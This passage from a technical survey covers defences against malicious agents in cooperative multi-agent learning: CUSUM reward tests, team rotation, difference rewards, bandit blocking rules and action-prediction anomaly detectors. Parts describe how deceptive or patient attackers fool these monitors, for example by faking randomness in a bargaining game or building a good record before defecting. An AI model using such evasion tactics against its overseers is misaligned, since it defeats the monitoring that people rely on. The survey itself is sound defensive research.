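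When the shortfall is 0.2, single rewards are nearly useless, because the attacked peer leaves the range hardly more often than an honest one. The average still works but needs about 326 rounds. By then the team has lost about 65 points to the attacker, compared with 14 for an attacker that takes a whole point each round.

The formula assumes that robot 1 knows when to start averaging. If robot 5 is honest for 1,000 rounds before an attacker takes it over, an average over its whole record needs about 121 attacked rounds to reveal a shortfall of 1. The usual remedy is CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running sum $S$ that can't fall below zero:

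$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + 9.5 - r).$$

This is the logarithm of the Bayesian factor above, except that good rewards can't build up credit. With an alarm at $S = 5$, CUSUM detects the one-point shortfall after about 10 rounds on average and raises a false alarm about once in 940 honest rounds. The single-reward test takes 44 rounds on average and raises a false alarm about once in 370.

### When rewards are not independent

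In practice, good and poor rewards tend to come in runs. A robot in a difficult wing gets several poor rewards in a row whoever its partner is. If the correlation between rewards in neighbouring rounds is 0.5 and halves with each further round of separation, the test that needed 14 rounds needs nearly 40. If robot 1 ignores the correlation and stops at 14, its false-alarm rate is about 8% instead of 1%.

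Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, were correlated across hundreds of steps. They first record complete episodes from a trained agent and estimate the mean reward at each step and the covariance $\Sigma$ between steps. They then test a weighted sum of new rewards, $\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}X$, where $X$ is the list of rewards and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This gives more weight to steps where rewards usually vary less. They prove that no other test has more power at the same false-alarm rate if the rewards are jointly normal and the mean reward drops by the same amount at every step.

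If a mission has a corridor stage and an office stage whose rewards are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, Greenberg and Mannor's formula implies that the weighted sum needs only 36% as many missions as the plain average to detect the same uniform shortfall. However, an attacker could concentrate its harm in the office stage, which gets less weight because its rewards are noisier. The method also needs reference data. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 episodes, though 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

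False alarms add up over repeated checks, so Greenberg and Mannor also resample their recorded episodes to find a threshold that limits false alarms over a whole monitoring period.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) shows how much these details matter under a shared reward. Two agents learned a task in which a speaker names a target and a listener moves to it. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed which target earned the reward. There was no attacker, but an attack would also appear to the detector as a change in reward.

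One detector compared the latest ten episode rewards with a sample of slightly earlier ones. It detected the change in only one run of three, and 18,424 episodes late, largely because its settings required all ten recent rewards to lie on one side of some value and more than 92% of the earlier ones on the other. Averaging the rewards over eight episodes before testing them cut the delay to about 104 episodes, but the detector then raised about 298 alarms before the change. One likely reason is that neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, so they move together and ten in a row can easily fall on one side by chance. The researchers' own detector, which tests how sharply the average is moving, detected the change after about 251 episodes and raised about 11 early alarms. Some of those may have been real changes, as the agents were still learning.

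### Who caused the shortfall

When robot 1 works only with robot 5, it can blame robot 5 for a shortfall in the reward because it knows that it is honest itself. The same shortfall in a team of five could come from any of robot 1's four peers.

Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, tested a simple method: suspecting the agents that have collected the least reward. The agents were traffic lights on simulated grids of 25 and 100 junctions, and the compromised ones either received false readings or showed the wrong lights. Ranking by reward gave an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level, for all four types of attack on both grids. Getting exactly 0.500 every time suggests that all the lights received the same total reward, so the ranking consisted entirely of ties. Murimi points out that congestion spreads, so a low reward at one junction may come from an attack at another, but this would normally move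 the AUC above or below 0.500.

The order in which agents fail can also mislead. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a domino effect in which an attacked agent deviates slightly and a more sensitive team-mate reacts so strongly that a detector flags the team-mate first. The paper's method starts from the first agent whose choice of action becomes unusually sensitive to small changes in its observations. It then works backwards, using the critic (the network that estimates the value of joint actions) to find which agents' actions were amplifying the problem. It identified the true source in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, in a navigation task and in the video game StarCraft II. The method assumes one source per episode and needs the internals of every agent's policy, which robot 1 would have only if it had kept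 copies from training. Its copy of robot 5's policy may also be out of date, because an attacker that took over robot 5 may have replaced the policy.

### Changing the teams

A team can work out which agent is causing a shortfall by changing who works with whom, without inspecting any agent's internal workings. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, work in two pairs, and each pair receives its own reward. Honest pairs average 10, and any pair containing D averages 9. In the first round, A works with B and C works with D, so C and D receive the low reward. In the second, A works with C and B works with D, so B and D receive it. If the rewards have no noise, these two rounds identify D, because only D was in the low-reward pair both times.

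With noise, the agents need to rotate through all six pairs several times. Scoring each agent by its average reward lowers the scores of D's partners too. A, for example, averages 9.67 because a third of its rounds are with D. If A's average is tested against the honest mean of 10 at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of wrongly flagging A rises from 15% after 15 rounds to 60% after 60.

The solution is to compare the pairs that contain an agent with the pairs that don't. For D the averages are 9 and 10, a difference of −1. For A they are 9.67 and 9.33, so A looks slightly better than average. The sample-size formula, adapted to a difference between two averages, gives 27 rounds to detect D, about twice the 14 needed to tell from a single pair that something is wrong. This comparison doesn't need a baseline, as long as all pairs get similar work.

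Identifying a malicious agent from rewards requires data that distinguishes the agents. If A and D always work together, their records are identical. If the team receives only the sum of the two pairs' rewards, that sum averages 19 however the agents are paired, so rotating partners doesn't help identify the malicious agent unless someone sits out.

D can also exploit the method by doing harm only when paired with A. A and D then both show a difference of −0.33, so B and C cannot tell from rewards whether A or D is malicious. A can tell because it knows its own behaviour, but B and C would have to trust A's report.

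### Difference rewards

Instead of changing the team, an agent can calculate what would have happened if a peer had acted differently. The difference reward for peer $j$ is the actual team reward minus the reward the team would have received if $j$ had taken a default action $c_j$:

$$D_j = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - R(s,\mathbf{a}_{-j},c_j),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-j}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. The idea comes from work on training cooperative teams, for which Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping*, cite a 2000 paper by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer. In the warehouse, suppose robot 5 searches nothing new and blocks a doorway, so that robot 3 clears four square metres instead of ten. The team receives 34 and would have received 40 if robot 5 had stood aside, so $D_5 = -6$. The score includes harm that robot 5 causes through someone else's results.

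The choice of default changes what the score measures. If the default is to stand still, a saboteur that searches at half speed still gets a positive score. If the default is what an honest robot would do, honest robots average about zero and any shortfall gives a negative score. This is more useful for detection but requires knowing the honest policy. Redundancy can hide sabotage under either default. If two robots guard the same exit and one would be enough, each has a difference reward of zero compared with standing still, and a saboteur could leave its post without lowering its score.

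The harder requirement is a model of the reward that would have resulted if robot 5 had behaved differently. For one step, robot 1 needs the state, everyone's actions and the reward function. Over a whole mission, it also has to predict how the other robots would have moved in response. Random errors in this model only slow detection. If they raise the standard deviation from 1 to 2, finding a shortfall of 1 takes 53 rounds instead of 14. Systematic errors are worse because they don't average out. If the model overestimates what an honest robot 5 could achieve by one point per round, robot 1 will flag an honest robot 5 as quickly as a real attacker.

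Attribution would be much easier if each agent received its own reward and reported it truthfully, but a malicious agent can corrupt what the others learn about rewards. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, studies an algorithm in which each agent fits a model of the team's average reward to its own private rewards and then repeatedly averages the model's parameters with its neighbours'. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, if a single malicious agent sends out its parameters but ignores everyone else's, all the models converge to the malicious agent's and the honest agents end up maximising its objective. In a reputation scheme, an attacker could therefore rewrite the baseline as well as its own record, so robot 1 shouldn't update its baseline from reports it can't check.

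A team can also limit the harm from malicious agents without identifying them. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies a central learner whose planned actions an unknown, fixed group of agents may override. The learner never identifies these agents and instead looks for a policy that works well despite their interference. This protects the team's results, but it produces no reputation scores and leaves the attackers in place.

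### Checking rewards and behaviour together

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) combines a reward test with a behaviour test in a framework called ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is read "aleph"). The framework protects an agent from a partner that can predict the agent's reasoning. The agent has a list of the types of partner it might face and normally uses Bayes' rule to choose among them. ℵ-IPOMDP adds a check on whether the partner fits any type on the list.

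The main test is a bargaining game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers a share of it to a receiver. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or bargains with a fixed minimum profit in mind, 0.1 or 0.5 of a unit. Refusing can bring better offers from a bargainer but not from a random sender, so the receiver accepts any offer from a sender it believes is random. A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer that no bargainer would make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts the very low offers that follow. Bayes' rule doesn't correct this mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. Without the extra check, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

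The reward check simulates many games against each type on the list and adds up the receiver's rewards in each game. The receiver's actual total must fall between the $\omega$ and $1-\omega$ percentiles of the simulated totals. The behaviour check compares the partner's actions with simulated ones. For types whose actions don't depend on the past, it compares how often each action occurs. For the others, it compresses the sequence of actions with the file-compression program gzip. A repetitive sequence compresses unusually well, so it is a poor match for a random sender. The receiver permanently removes any type that fails either check, and once the list is empty, it refuses every further offer.

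Even though Alon and colleagues assumed that the deceiver knew exactly how the checks worked, the threat of refusal forced it to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total near the expected one. With $\omega = 0.3$, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

That setting is very strict, however. At any given round, 30% of genuinely random senders fall below the lower percentile and 30% above the upper one, so 60% fail the reward check, which runs every round. When Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, the strict ones made the receiver cut off genuinely random senders and lose the reward it would have earned from them. Against deceivers, the receiver's average reward ranged from almost nothing to almost half a unit per round, and no combination was best against every sender.

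In a second game, the players learned their rewards only at the end, so only the behaviour check could work. A player that had been losing 2 points a round to a deeper-thinking opponent detected the mismatch and switched to the strategy with the best worst case. Both players then earned 0.

These games are easier than the warehouse in some ways. There are only two players, so attribution is trivial, and the list of honest types is given in advance. The deceiver also wants money, so the other player can threaten it by refusing to cooperate, whereas a saboteur that wants the team to fail would welcome that refusal.

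### Weak but honest peers

A reward test measures how far a peer falls short and gives no reason for it. Raissouni and colleagues try to separate willingness from ability by scoring trust and competence independently. Trust is a moving average of whether two agents cooperated, so a peer that saves its battery instead of helping loses trust even if it is skilled. Competence is the inverse of the agent's temporal-difference error, $c_i = 1/\delta_i$. An agent's reputation is then

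$$\text{Rep}_i = w_1 \times (\text{average trust in } i) + w_2 \times c_i,$$

with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that the designer chooses. Each agent listens only to the four neighbours with the highest reputations, and adds their assessments to its own reward while it learns.

Raissouni and colleagues tested the full method, which also rewards agents for staying near one another, on simulated hunters that had to surround prey together. On a 13-by-13 grid with 20 hunters, those using the method earned 78% more reward than hunters learning alone and 16% more than hunters using an earlier method with unfiltered peer assessments. None of the hunters was malicious, so the results show that filtering helps honest agents learn, but not whether it would catch an attacker.

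The competence formula looks fragile as a way to identify malicious agents. A temporal-difference error measures surprise more than skill, so a weak agent that has learned to expect its own poor results has an error near zero and a very high competence score. An error of 0.01 gives a score of 100, which far outweighs a trust score that never exceeds 1, while an error of −0.01 gives −100. The agents also calculate and share their own errors, so a malicious one could report a small positive error to get a high score.

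Adding the two scores also loses the distinction between weak and malicious peers, as in the mixed score of Lou et al., so a team that wants to treat them differently has to keep the scores separate.

The team could also compare each robot with its own record. Suppose robot 4 has an old camera and clears five square metres a minute everywhere, while robot 5 clears ten in empty corridors and none in the rooms that matter. If they spend equal time in each, both average five. Robot 4 is below the team's baseline but consistent with its own record. Robot 5's drop in the important rooms is a reason to suspect it, but not a conclusive one, since a camera that fails in dark rooms could produce the same pattern. An attacker that has cleared five square metres a minute everywhere since its first supervised mission would have the same reward record as robot 4, but the team can still limit the damage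 by assigning both to the corridors.

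## Blocking peers whose recommendations pay badly

The strongest proofs about blocking malicious peers come from a setting where each agent earns its own reward and peers can influence it only through advice. Suppose the robots now search separate but similar buildings. At each step, a robot picks one of 100 search patterns and receives its own noisy reward. Occasionally, it asks a peer which pattern works best. If robot 5 recommends a bad pattern, robot 1 can try it and learn from its own rewards that the pattern is bad.

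### Regret and upper confidence bounds

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among $K$ options, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. (The name comes from slot machines.) If $\mu_1$ is the average of the best option and $\mu_k$ that of option $k$, the gap $\Delta_k = \mu_1 - \mu_k$ is the expected loss from choosing $k$ once. An agent's regret is its total expected loss over $T$ steps:

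$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\mu_1 - \mu_{I_t}\right],$$

where $I_t$ is the option it chooses at step $t$. An agent that never learns has regret proportional to $T$. A good learner's regret grows only with $\log T$.

The usual way to achieve this is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. At each step the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log t}{N_k}},$$

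where $\hat\mu_k$ is the option's average reward so far, $N_k$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $\alpha$ controls how much the agent explores. For example, at step 10,000 with $\alpha = 4$, an option that averaged 0.6 over 1,000 tries has an index of 0.79. One that averaged 0.3 over 100 tries has an index of 0.91, so the agent tries it again.

The agent stops choosing a bad option once the square root is smaller than the gap, which takes roughly $\alpha \log T/\Delta_k^2$ tries. Each try adds $\Delta_k$ to the regret, so the option adds about $\alpha \log T/\Delta_k$ in total. If all the gaps equal $\Delta$, an agent working alone on $K$ options has regret of order $K \log T/\Delta$.

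### Dividing the options

A team can do better if each member explores only some of the options and passes on the best one it finds. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) builds on a cooperative algorithm by Chawla and colleagues that works in phases. Phase $j$ ends at step $j^\beta$, so with $\beta = 2$ the phases end at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and each is longer than the last. In every phase, each honest agent does the following:

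1. It uses UCB to choose among its active options only. These are a fixed subset of $S$ options, called its sticky set, and two others that can change.
2. At the end of the phase, it takes the option it chose most often in that phase as its estimate of the best.
3. It asks a random peer for a recommendation. An honest peer names its own best estimate, and a malicious peer can name anything.
4. If the recommended option isn't already active, it replaces whichever of the two changeable options the agent chose less often.

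With 25 honest agents and 100 options, the sticky sets can have four options each. Once the best option has spread through the team, each agent chooses among about six options instead of 100, and its regret is of order $(K/n)\log T/\Delta$, where $n$ is the number of honest agents. The agents also communicate very little, with each one asking for 1,000 recommendations in a million steps and receiving the name of one option each time.

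One malicious agent can remove the whole benefit of collaboration, even by recommending options at random. Each honest agent asks it about once every $n$ phases and hears of any particular bad option from it about once every $nK$ phases, so every bad option keeps returning to the active set. While an option is out of use, its UCB index slowly rises with $\log t$, so the agent must test it again when it returns. In the long run, the agent tests all $K$ options about as thoroughly as it would alone. Vial and colleagues prove that an honest agent's regret is then at least of order $K\log T/\Delta$, however many honest agents there are.

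### The blocking test

In their solution, each honest agent blocks peers that give bad advice. If a peer recommends an option at the end of phase $j-1$ and that option isn't the agent's most-used one in phase $j$, the agent stops asking that peer until after phase $j^\eta$, where $\eta > 1$.

Suppose $\eta = 2$ and robot 5's recommendation fails the test in phase 10. Robot 1 then doesn't ask robot 5 again until the end of phase 101. If robot 5 gives another bad recommendation then, that recommendation fails the test in phase 102, and the next block lasts until phase 10,404. With $\beta = 2$, that phase ends after 108 million steps, and by then robot 5 has made two bad recommendations to robot 1.

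The blocks have to be short at first because honest agents make mistakes while they have little data, and the team needs those agents back to spread the best option. Later, honest agents rarely make mistakes, so long blocks do little harm. Vial and colleagues compare this to Stack Exchange, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations. Here, though, a block's length depends only on the current phase, not on the peer's record. Robot 1 stores only one number for each peer, the phase in which that peer's block ends.

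With $m$ malicious agents, regret under this rule is of order $(m + K/n)\log T/\Delta$, and never worse in order than working alone. For equal gaps and $\eta = 2$, the part of their bound that grows with $T$ is

$$\frac{4\alpha \log T}{\Delta} \times \min\{\,3(m+2) + S + 1,\; K - 1\,\}.$$

With 100 options, sticky sets of four and ten malicious agents, the second factor is 41, compared with 99 for an agent working alone. The factor stays below 99 for up to 29 malicious agents, so the 25 honest agents can gain from cooperating even when outnumbered.

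### Why a good record doesn't help an attacker

The proof divides time into three periods. In the first, honest agents make mistakes and block one another, but the blocks are short enough for the best option to reach everyone. The expected length of this period doesn't depend on $T$, so it adds only a constant to the regret. After this period, every honest agent uses the best option most often and blocks any peer that recommends another option.

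The second period lasts until step $T^{1/K}$. Malicious agents may cause every bad option to be tried during this period, but it is so short that the resulting regret is only about $K\log(T^{1/K})/\Delta = \log T/\Delta$.

In the third period, with $\eta = 2$, a block that starts at step $t$ lasts until about step $t^2$. A malicious agent can therefore make bad recommendations only at around steps $T^{1/K}$, $T^{2/K}$, $T^{4/K}$ and so on, or about seven times for 100 options. The early ones also do less harm, because the reward lost by testing an option up to step $t$ grows with $\log t$, so testing up to step $\sqrt{T}$ loses half as much as testing up to step $T$. Taking this into account, Vial and colleagues show that each malicious agent causes about as much lost reward as three extra options, however large $K$ and $T$ are.

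The argument holds regardless of how a malicious agent behaved before its bad recommendation. Under many of the scores described earlier, an attacker can build up a good reputation and then exploit it. Here, past good recommendations do not protect an agent, because the test applies only to the latest one. The bound also holds for attackers that collude or can see every honest agent's choices and rewards.

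A patient attacker can still do some harm by behaving honestly until late in the run, when testing a bad option adds the most regret. Vial and colleagues suspect that regret proportional to $m$ is therefore unavoidable. To do better, honest agents would have to block attackers who were still behaving exactly like honest agents, so they would also block one another.

The scheme judges agents by the results of their recommendations and doesn't try to work out which ones are malicious. A malicious agent that only ever recommends the best option may never be detected, but its advice does no harm. This is enough for a team that only wants good results, but it doesn't give an operator a list of compromised robots.

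In simulations with 25 honest agents, ten malicious ones and 100 options, blocking cut regret to less than half that of the algorithm without blocking. Regret with blocking was closer to that of an ideal version, in which honest agents knew from the start who was malicious, than to that of agents working alone. Results were similar when the options were films, with average rewards estimated from real ratings.

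### When honest agents block each other

The 2020 proof assumes that every agent can ask every other agent for recommendations. If some agents can't, mistaken blocks can cut an honest agent off from the best option.

Robots 1, 2 and 3 are honest and stand in a line, so robot 2 can talk to both of the others but robots 1 and 3 can't talk to each other. Robot 5 is malicious and can talk to all three. There are six search patterns:

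| Pattern | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The sticky sets are A and B for robot 1, C and D for robot 2, and E and F for robot 3. In phase 10, robot 2 also has E and F active, and robot 3 also has C and D. Assume that in every phase, each robot uses its best active pattern most. Robot 1 already knows A, so its requests don't matter.

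| Phase | Robot 2 uses most | Robot 3 uses most | At the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | C | C | Robot 3 asks robot 5, which recommends B |
| 11 | C | B | Robot 3 asks robot 2, which recommends C; robot 2 asks robot 1, which recommends A |
| 12 | A | B | Robot 3 blocks robot 2 until phase 144, because C failed the test |

Robot 2 gave honest advice one phase before it learned about A. Robot 3 can now ask only robot 5, which keeps recommending B. Since B is robot 3's most-used pattern, robot 5 passes every test. Robot 3 can't ask robot 2 again until the end of phase 145 (step 21,025). By then it has lost about 6,300 points by using B instead of A. It would have lost roughly 400 working alone on all six patterns with $\alpha = 4$.

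If robot 3 could also communicate with robot 1, it would probably learn about A within a few phases, and the mistaken block would hardly matter.

Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, prove that this can get much worse on longer lines. Their example has $n$ honest agents in a line, one malicious agent connected to all of them, and $n$ options. One option is best, just under half are mediocre and differ only slightly, and the other half pay nothing. The agents in the right half of the line start with only options that pay nothing.

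The malicious agent waits until phase 256 and then gives a mediocre option to one of the agents on the right. That agent next asks its left-hand neighbour, which knows only worthless options, and blocks it until phase $258^2 = 66{,}564$. When the block is about to end, the malicious agent gives a slightly better mediocre option to the next agent. This agent then blocks its left-hand neighbour until about phase 4.4 billion. Each block roughly squares the phase number, so the delay grows doubly exponentially with the length of the line. With $n$ agents, the last agent's regret is nearly proportional to $T$ until around step $e^{e^{n/3}}$. Ignoring constants, that is about $5\times10^{23}$ steps for twelve agents.

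This result concerns expected regret, and a typical run may not go so badly. The chain of mistakes occurs only if agents ask particular neighbours at particular times, and the proof guarantees this only with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the line grows. But when the chain does occur, the delay is so long that it still dominates the average.

### Waiting until your own estimate has settled

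In the bad example, an agent always blocks an honest neighbour just after changing its own mind about which option is best. The 2022 paper therefore adds a condition. An agent blocks a peer after phase $j$ only if both of these are true:

- the agent has chosen the recommended option no more than $\kappa_j$ times since the start;
- the agent's own best estimate has stayed the same since phase $\theta_j$.

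Vial and colleagues set $\kappa_j = j^{1.5}$ and $\theta_j = j - \log j$ in their simulations. At phase 100, the conditions are therefore at most 1,000 choices out of 10,000 steps and a best estimate that has not changed since phase 95.

Under the new rule, robot 3 doesn't block robot 2 in phase 12, because it switched from C to B only in phase 11. At the end of each phase, it has an even chance of asking robot 2 and hearing about A. From that point, it loses about 8 points on average by using B instead of A, compared with 6,300 under the old rule. Robot 5 could also recommend F right after robot 3 switched and not be blocked. But the waiting time grows slowly, to only about seven phases by phase 1,000.

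Settling also gives honest neighbours time to catch up. If robot 3's estimate has stayed the same long enough for robot 2 to ask it for a recommendation, robot 2 has had the chance to try robot 3's best option. Once the robots have enough data, robot 2 won't recommend anything much worse, so robot 3 will use its recommendation often enough for that recommendation to pass the first condition. Vial and colleagues prove that honest agents eventually stop blocking one another, after which the best option spreads like a rumour.

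For any connected network of honest agents, the regret of agent $i$ is then of order

$$\left(d_{\text{mal}}(i) + \frac{K}{n}\right)\frac{\log T}{\Delta},$$

plus a term that doesn't depend on $T$, where $d_{\text{mal}}(i)$ is the number of malicious agents directly connected to $i$. In the long run, attackers elsewhere in the network have no effect on this leading term. An agent with no malicious neighbours has the same leading term as in a completely honest team.

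However, the theorem's guarantee can take very many steps to become useful. The extra term is polynomial in the numbers of agents and options and in $1/\Delta$, which is far better than doubly exponential, but it includes $(K/\Delta)^2$. With 100 options and a gap of 0.1, that part is a million before any constants. For a mission of 100,000 steps, the theorem guarantees practically nothing, and the simulations are better evidence.

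Those simulations used 25 honest and 10 malicious agents in random networks, where each pair had a link with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4. One group of attackers recommended random bad options. A smarter group recommended whichever inactive bad option the honest agent had tried least. As links became rarer, the old rule became worse than not blocking against the first group, and worse than not communicating against the second. The new rule beat both alternatives in every network. It also improved as links became rarer, since each honest agent then had fewer malicious neighbours. The old rule was somewhat better than the new one when every agent could talk to every other, because it blocks attackers sooner and mistaken blocks matter less there.

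### What the proofs need

These guarantees depend on several conditions.

- The options must have the same reward distributions for every agent, and these must not change. If robot 2's building has wide halls and robot 3's has narrow corridors, an honest recommendation from robot 2 can fail robot 3's test.
- Each agent must see its own true rewards, which rules out the shared reward of the original warehouse team.
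- The honest agents must form a connected network. If the only route between two honest groups runs through malicious agents, one group may never hear of the best option.
- At least one honest agent must have the best option in its sticky set. If 25 agents each pick four of 100 options at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them does. Sets of 19 reduce this to below 1%, but each agent then has more to explore. To choose the size, the agents also need a rough idea of how many of them are honest.

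*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) shows what can go wrong when agents don't see their own rewards. In its model, an agent sees only evaluators' ratings of its actions, and in some situations most evaluators are dishonest. If four robots report that B is better than A and one reports the opposite, the agent can't tell from the reports whether the four are lying or the one is. Unless it knows which group is honest, it must do badly in one of the two cases, with regret that grows in proportion to $T$. Taking the median or any other summary of the ratings doesn't help.

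Occasional checks against the truth solve this problem. Ghasemi and Crowley's method uses these checks to learn in which situations to trust each evaluator. In their experiments, it recovered the correct ratings when 80% of the evaluators were adversarial. In Vial and colleagues' scheme, every reward is such a check, so honest agents don't need to be in the majority.

### Filtering reports instead of blocking peers

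Other researchers let agents share their average reward for each option, which gives more information than naming only the best one. Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, propose DeMABAR, an algorithm that filters these reports without blocking anyone. For each option, an agent sorts its neighbours' averages, discards the highest and lowest few, and takes the mean of the rest. With ten reports, of which at most two are malicious, it discards two from each end. Any malicious report that remains must lie between two honest ones, so it can't move the mean far.

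The agents need to know an upper limit $a$ on the malicious share of any honest agent's neighbourhood, and it must be below one half. The main part of each honest agent's regret is then of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2a}\sum_k \frac{\log^2 T}{v\,\Delta_k},$$

where $v$ is roughly the number of agents in its neighbourhood. More neighbours therefore mean less regret, even with attackers among them. An earlier filtering method by Zhu and colleagues improved on working alone by only a constant factor. *Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2024) notes that this method helps only if at least two thirds of each agent's neighbours are honest, and makes results worse otherwise.

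DeMABAR's bound contains $\log^2 T$, while the bound for an agent working alone contains $\log T$, so small teams may gain nothing. Ignoring constants, with $T = 50{,}000$ and a malicious share of up to 20%, an agent needs more than 18 neighbours before DeMABAR's bound is the better one. When Hu and colleagues tested DeMABAR on a small network with two malicious agents, an algorithm without communication did about as well. They think the network was probably too small to show the benefit.

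Filtering keeps no record of which reports an agent discarded, so an attacker's past reports don't count against it in later rounds. This is safe as long as the number of malicious neighbours stays within the limit. Blocking needs no such limit, but each agent must be able to test advice by itself. Testing advice is harder in reinforcement learning, where a recommended action can turn out badly because of the state of the world or what team-mates did at the same time. Vial and colleagues leave open whether their approach can work there.

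## Evidence from actions

When robot 1 can watch robot 5, it can judge robot 5's actions instead of relying on a shared reward. Robot 1 learns from examples to predict what an honest robot would do in the same situation, and uses that prediction as the baseline.

### Predicting a peer's next action

Lischke, Rahman and colleagues built an early detector of this kind in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier inputs from step to step, predicts each agent's next action from the whole team's recent states and actions. The detector treats an action as normal if its predicted probability was at least 0.10 in tasks with five possible actions, or 0.05 in a task with nine. A second network learns to recognise attacks from examples. Together, the networks caught 83% to 99% of the anomalous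 actions. However, in five of the six tests where the attacker was active only a quarter of the time, at most 39% of the alarms were correct.

Robot 1 has neither the whole team's observations nor examples of future attacks. Kazari and colleagues designed their 2023 detector for an observer in this position:

1. The team finishes training, and its policies stay fixed from then on.
2. Robot 1 trains one recurrent network for each peer on 20,000 episodes of normal play. The network for robot 5 takes robot 1's own history of observations and actions, and gives a probability $p_t(a)$ for each action $a$ that robot 5 might take next.
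3. When robot 5 takes action $a_t$, robot 1 compares that action's probability with the probability of the likeliest action:

$$z_t = \log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

4. Robot 1 averages these normality scores over a window of the last $w$ steps and flags robot 5 if the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose robot 1 expects robot 5 to go forward, left or right at a junction with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Going forward scores $\log(0.7/0.7) = 0$, going left scores $\log(0.2/0.7) = -1.25$ and going right scores $\log(0.1/0.7) = -1.95$. If robot 5 meets four such junctions and goes right, left, right and forward, its average is −1.29. In the long run, an honest robot 5 would average $0.2 \times (-1.25) + 0.1 \times (-1.95) = -0.45$.

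Dividing by the most likely action's probability matters when robot 1 is unsure what to expect. In an open hall where the three actions have probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, every action scores between −0.03 and 0. Without the division, even the most likely action would score $\log 0.34 = -1.08$, and honest robots would lose reputation for entering open halls.

As with rewards, a longer average is less noisy but slower to reveal an attack that starts late. With a threshold of −0.9 and a window of four junctions like the one above, robot 5's average has an 11% chance of falling below the threshold if the robot is honest and a 67% chance if it chooses at random. With a window of 20, the chances are 0.3% and 81%. If robot 5 is honest for 50 steps and then starts choosing at random, its 20-step average takes about 15 more steps to fall below −0.9, and the average over its whole record takes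 about 137.

### Results with a fixed list of actions

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two StarCraft II battles (with teams of five and ten units), a predator-prey task with three hunters, and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a grid. One agent was the victim and the others watched it. In the action attack, a policy trained to minimise the team's reward chose the victim's actions. The observation attack altered what the victim saw so its own policy chose harmful actions. The table gives the AUC when the window covered the whole episode.

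| Task | Action attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, five units | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, ten units | 1 | 0.999 |
| Predator-prey | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the ten-unit battle, which can last 150 steps, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack started at a random point in the first half of the episode, detection took up to about 20 steps. The predator-prey episodes last only 25 steps, and detection took up a larger share of them. At the start of a hunt, the five possible actions are almost equally likely, so every action scores close to 0. In StarCraft, the units have more than ten actions, and some are so unlikely in a given situation that taking just one lowers the score sharply.

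The detector therefore works best where honest behaviour is predictable. These attackers also weren't trained to evade the detector, and attackers that are trained to do so are much harder to catch.

### Continuous actions

Robots usually control motors, whose speeds can take any value in a range. An observer could divide each range into a few levels and use the 2023 detector, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With three levels per dimension, a five-dimensional action has 243 combinations and a nine-dimensional one has 19,683.

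The 2025 detector by Kazari and colleagues predicts a Gaussian distribution instead. For an action with $d$ dimensions, the network gives a mean $\mu_t$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, which describes how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. This takes 20 numbers for five dimensions and 54 for nine. The normality score is again the logarithm of a ratio, now between the density at the chosen action and the highest density. For a Gaussian, it simplifies to

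$$z_t = -\tfrac12\,(a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t).$$

Suppose an action consists of the speeds of robot 5's left and right wheels. Robot 1 expects each speed to be 0.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and expects a correlation of 0.9 between them because robot 5 mostly drives straight. If robot 5 runs its left wheel at 0.6 m/s and its right wheel at 0.4 m/s, each speed is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is very unusual and scores −10. If robot 1 ignored the correlation, the same action would score −1, the average for an honest robot.

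That average is $-d/2$ in every situation. To see why, write $\Sigma_t = LL^\top$ and $y = L^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t)$. If the predicted Gaussian is right, this turns an honest peer's action into $d$ independent standard normal variables, so

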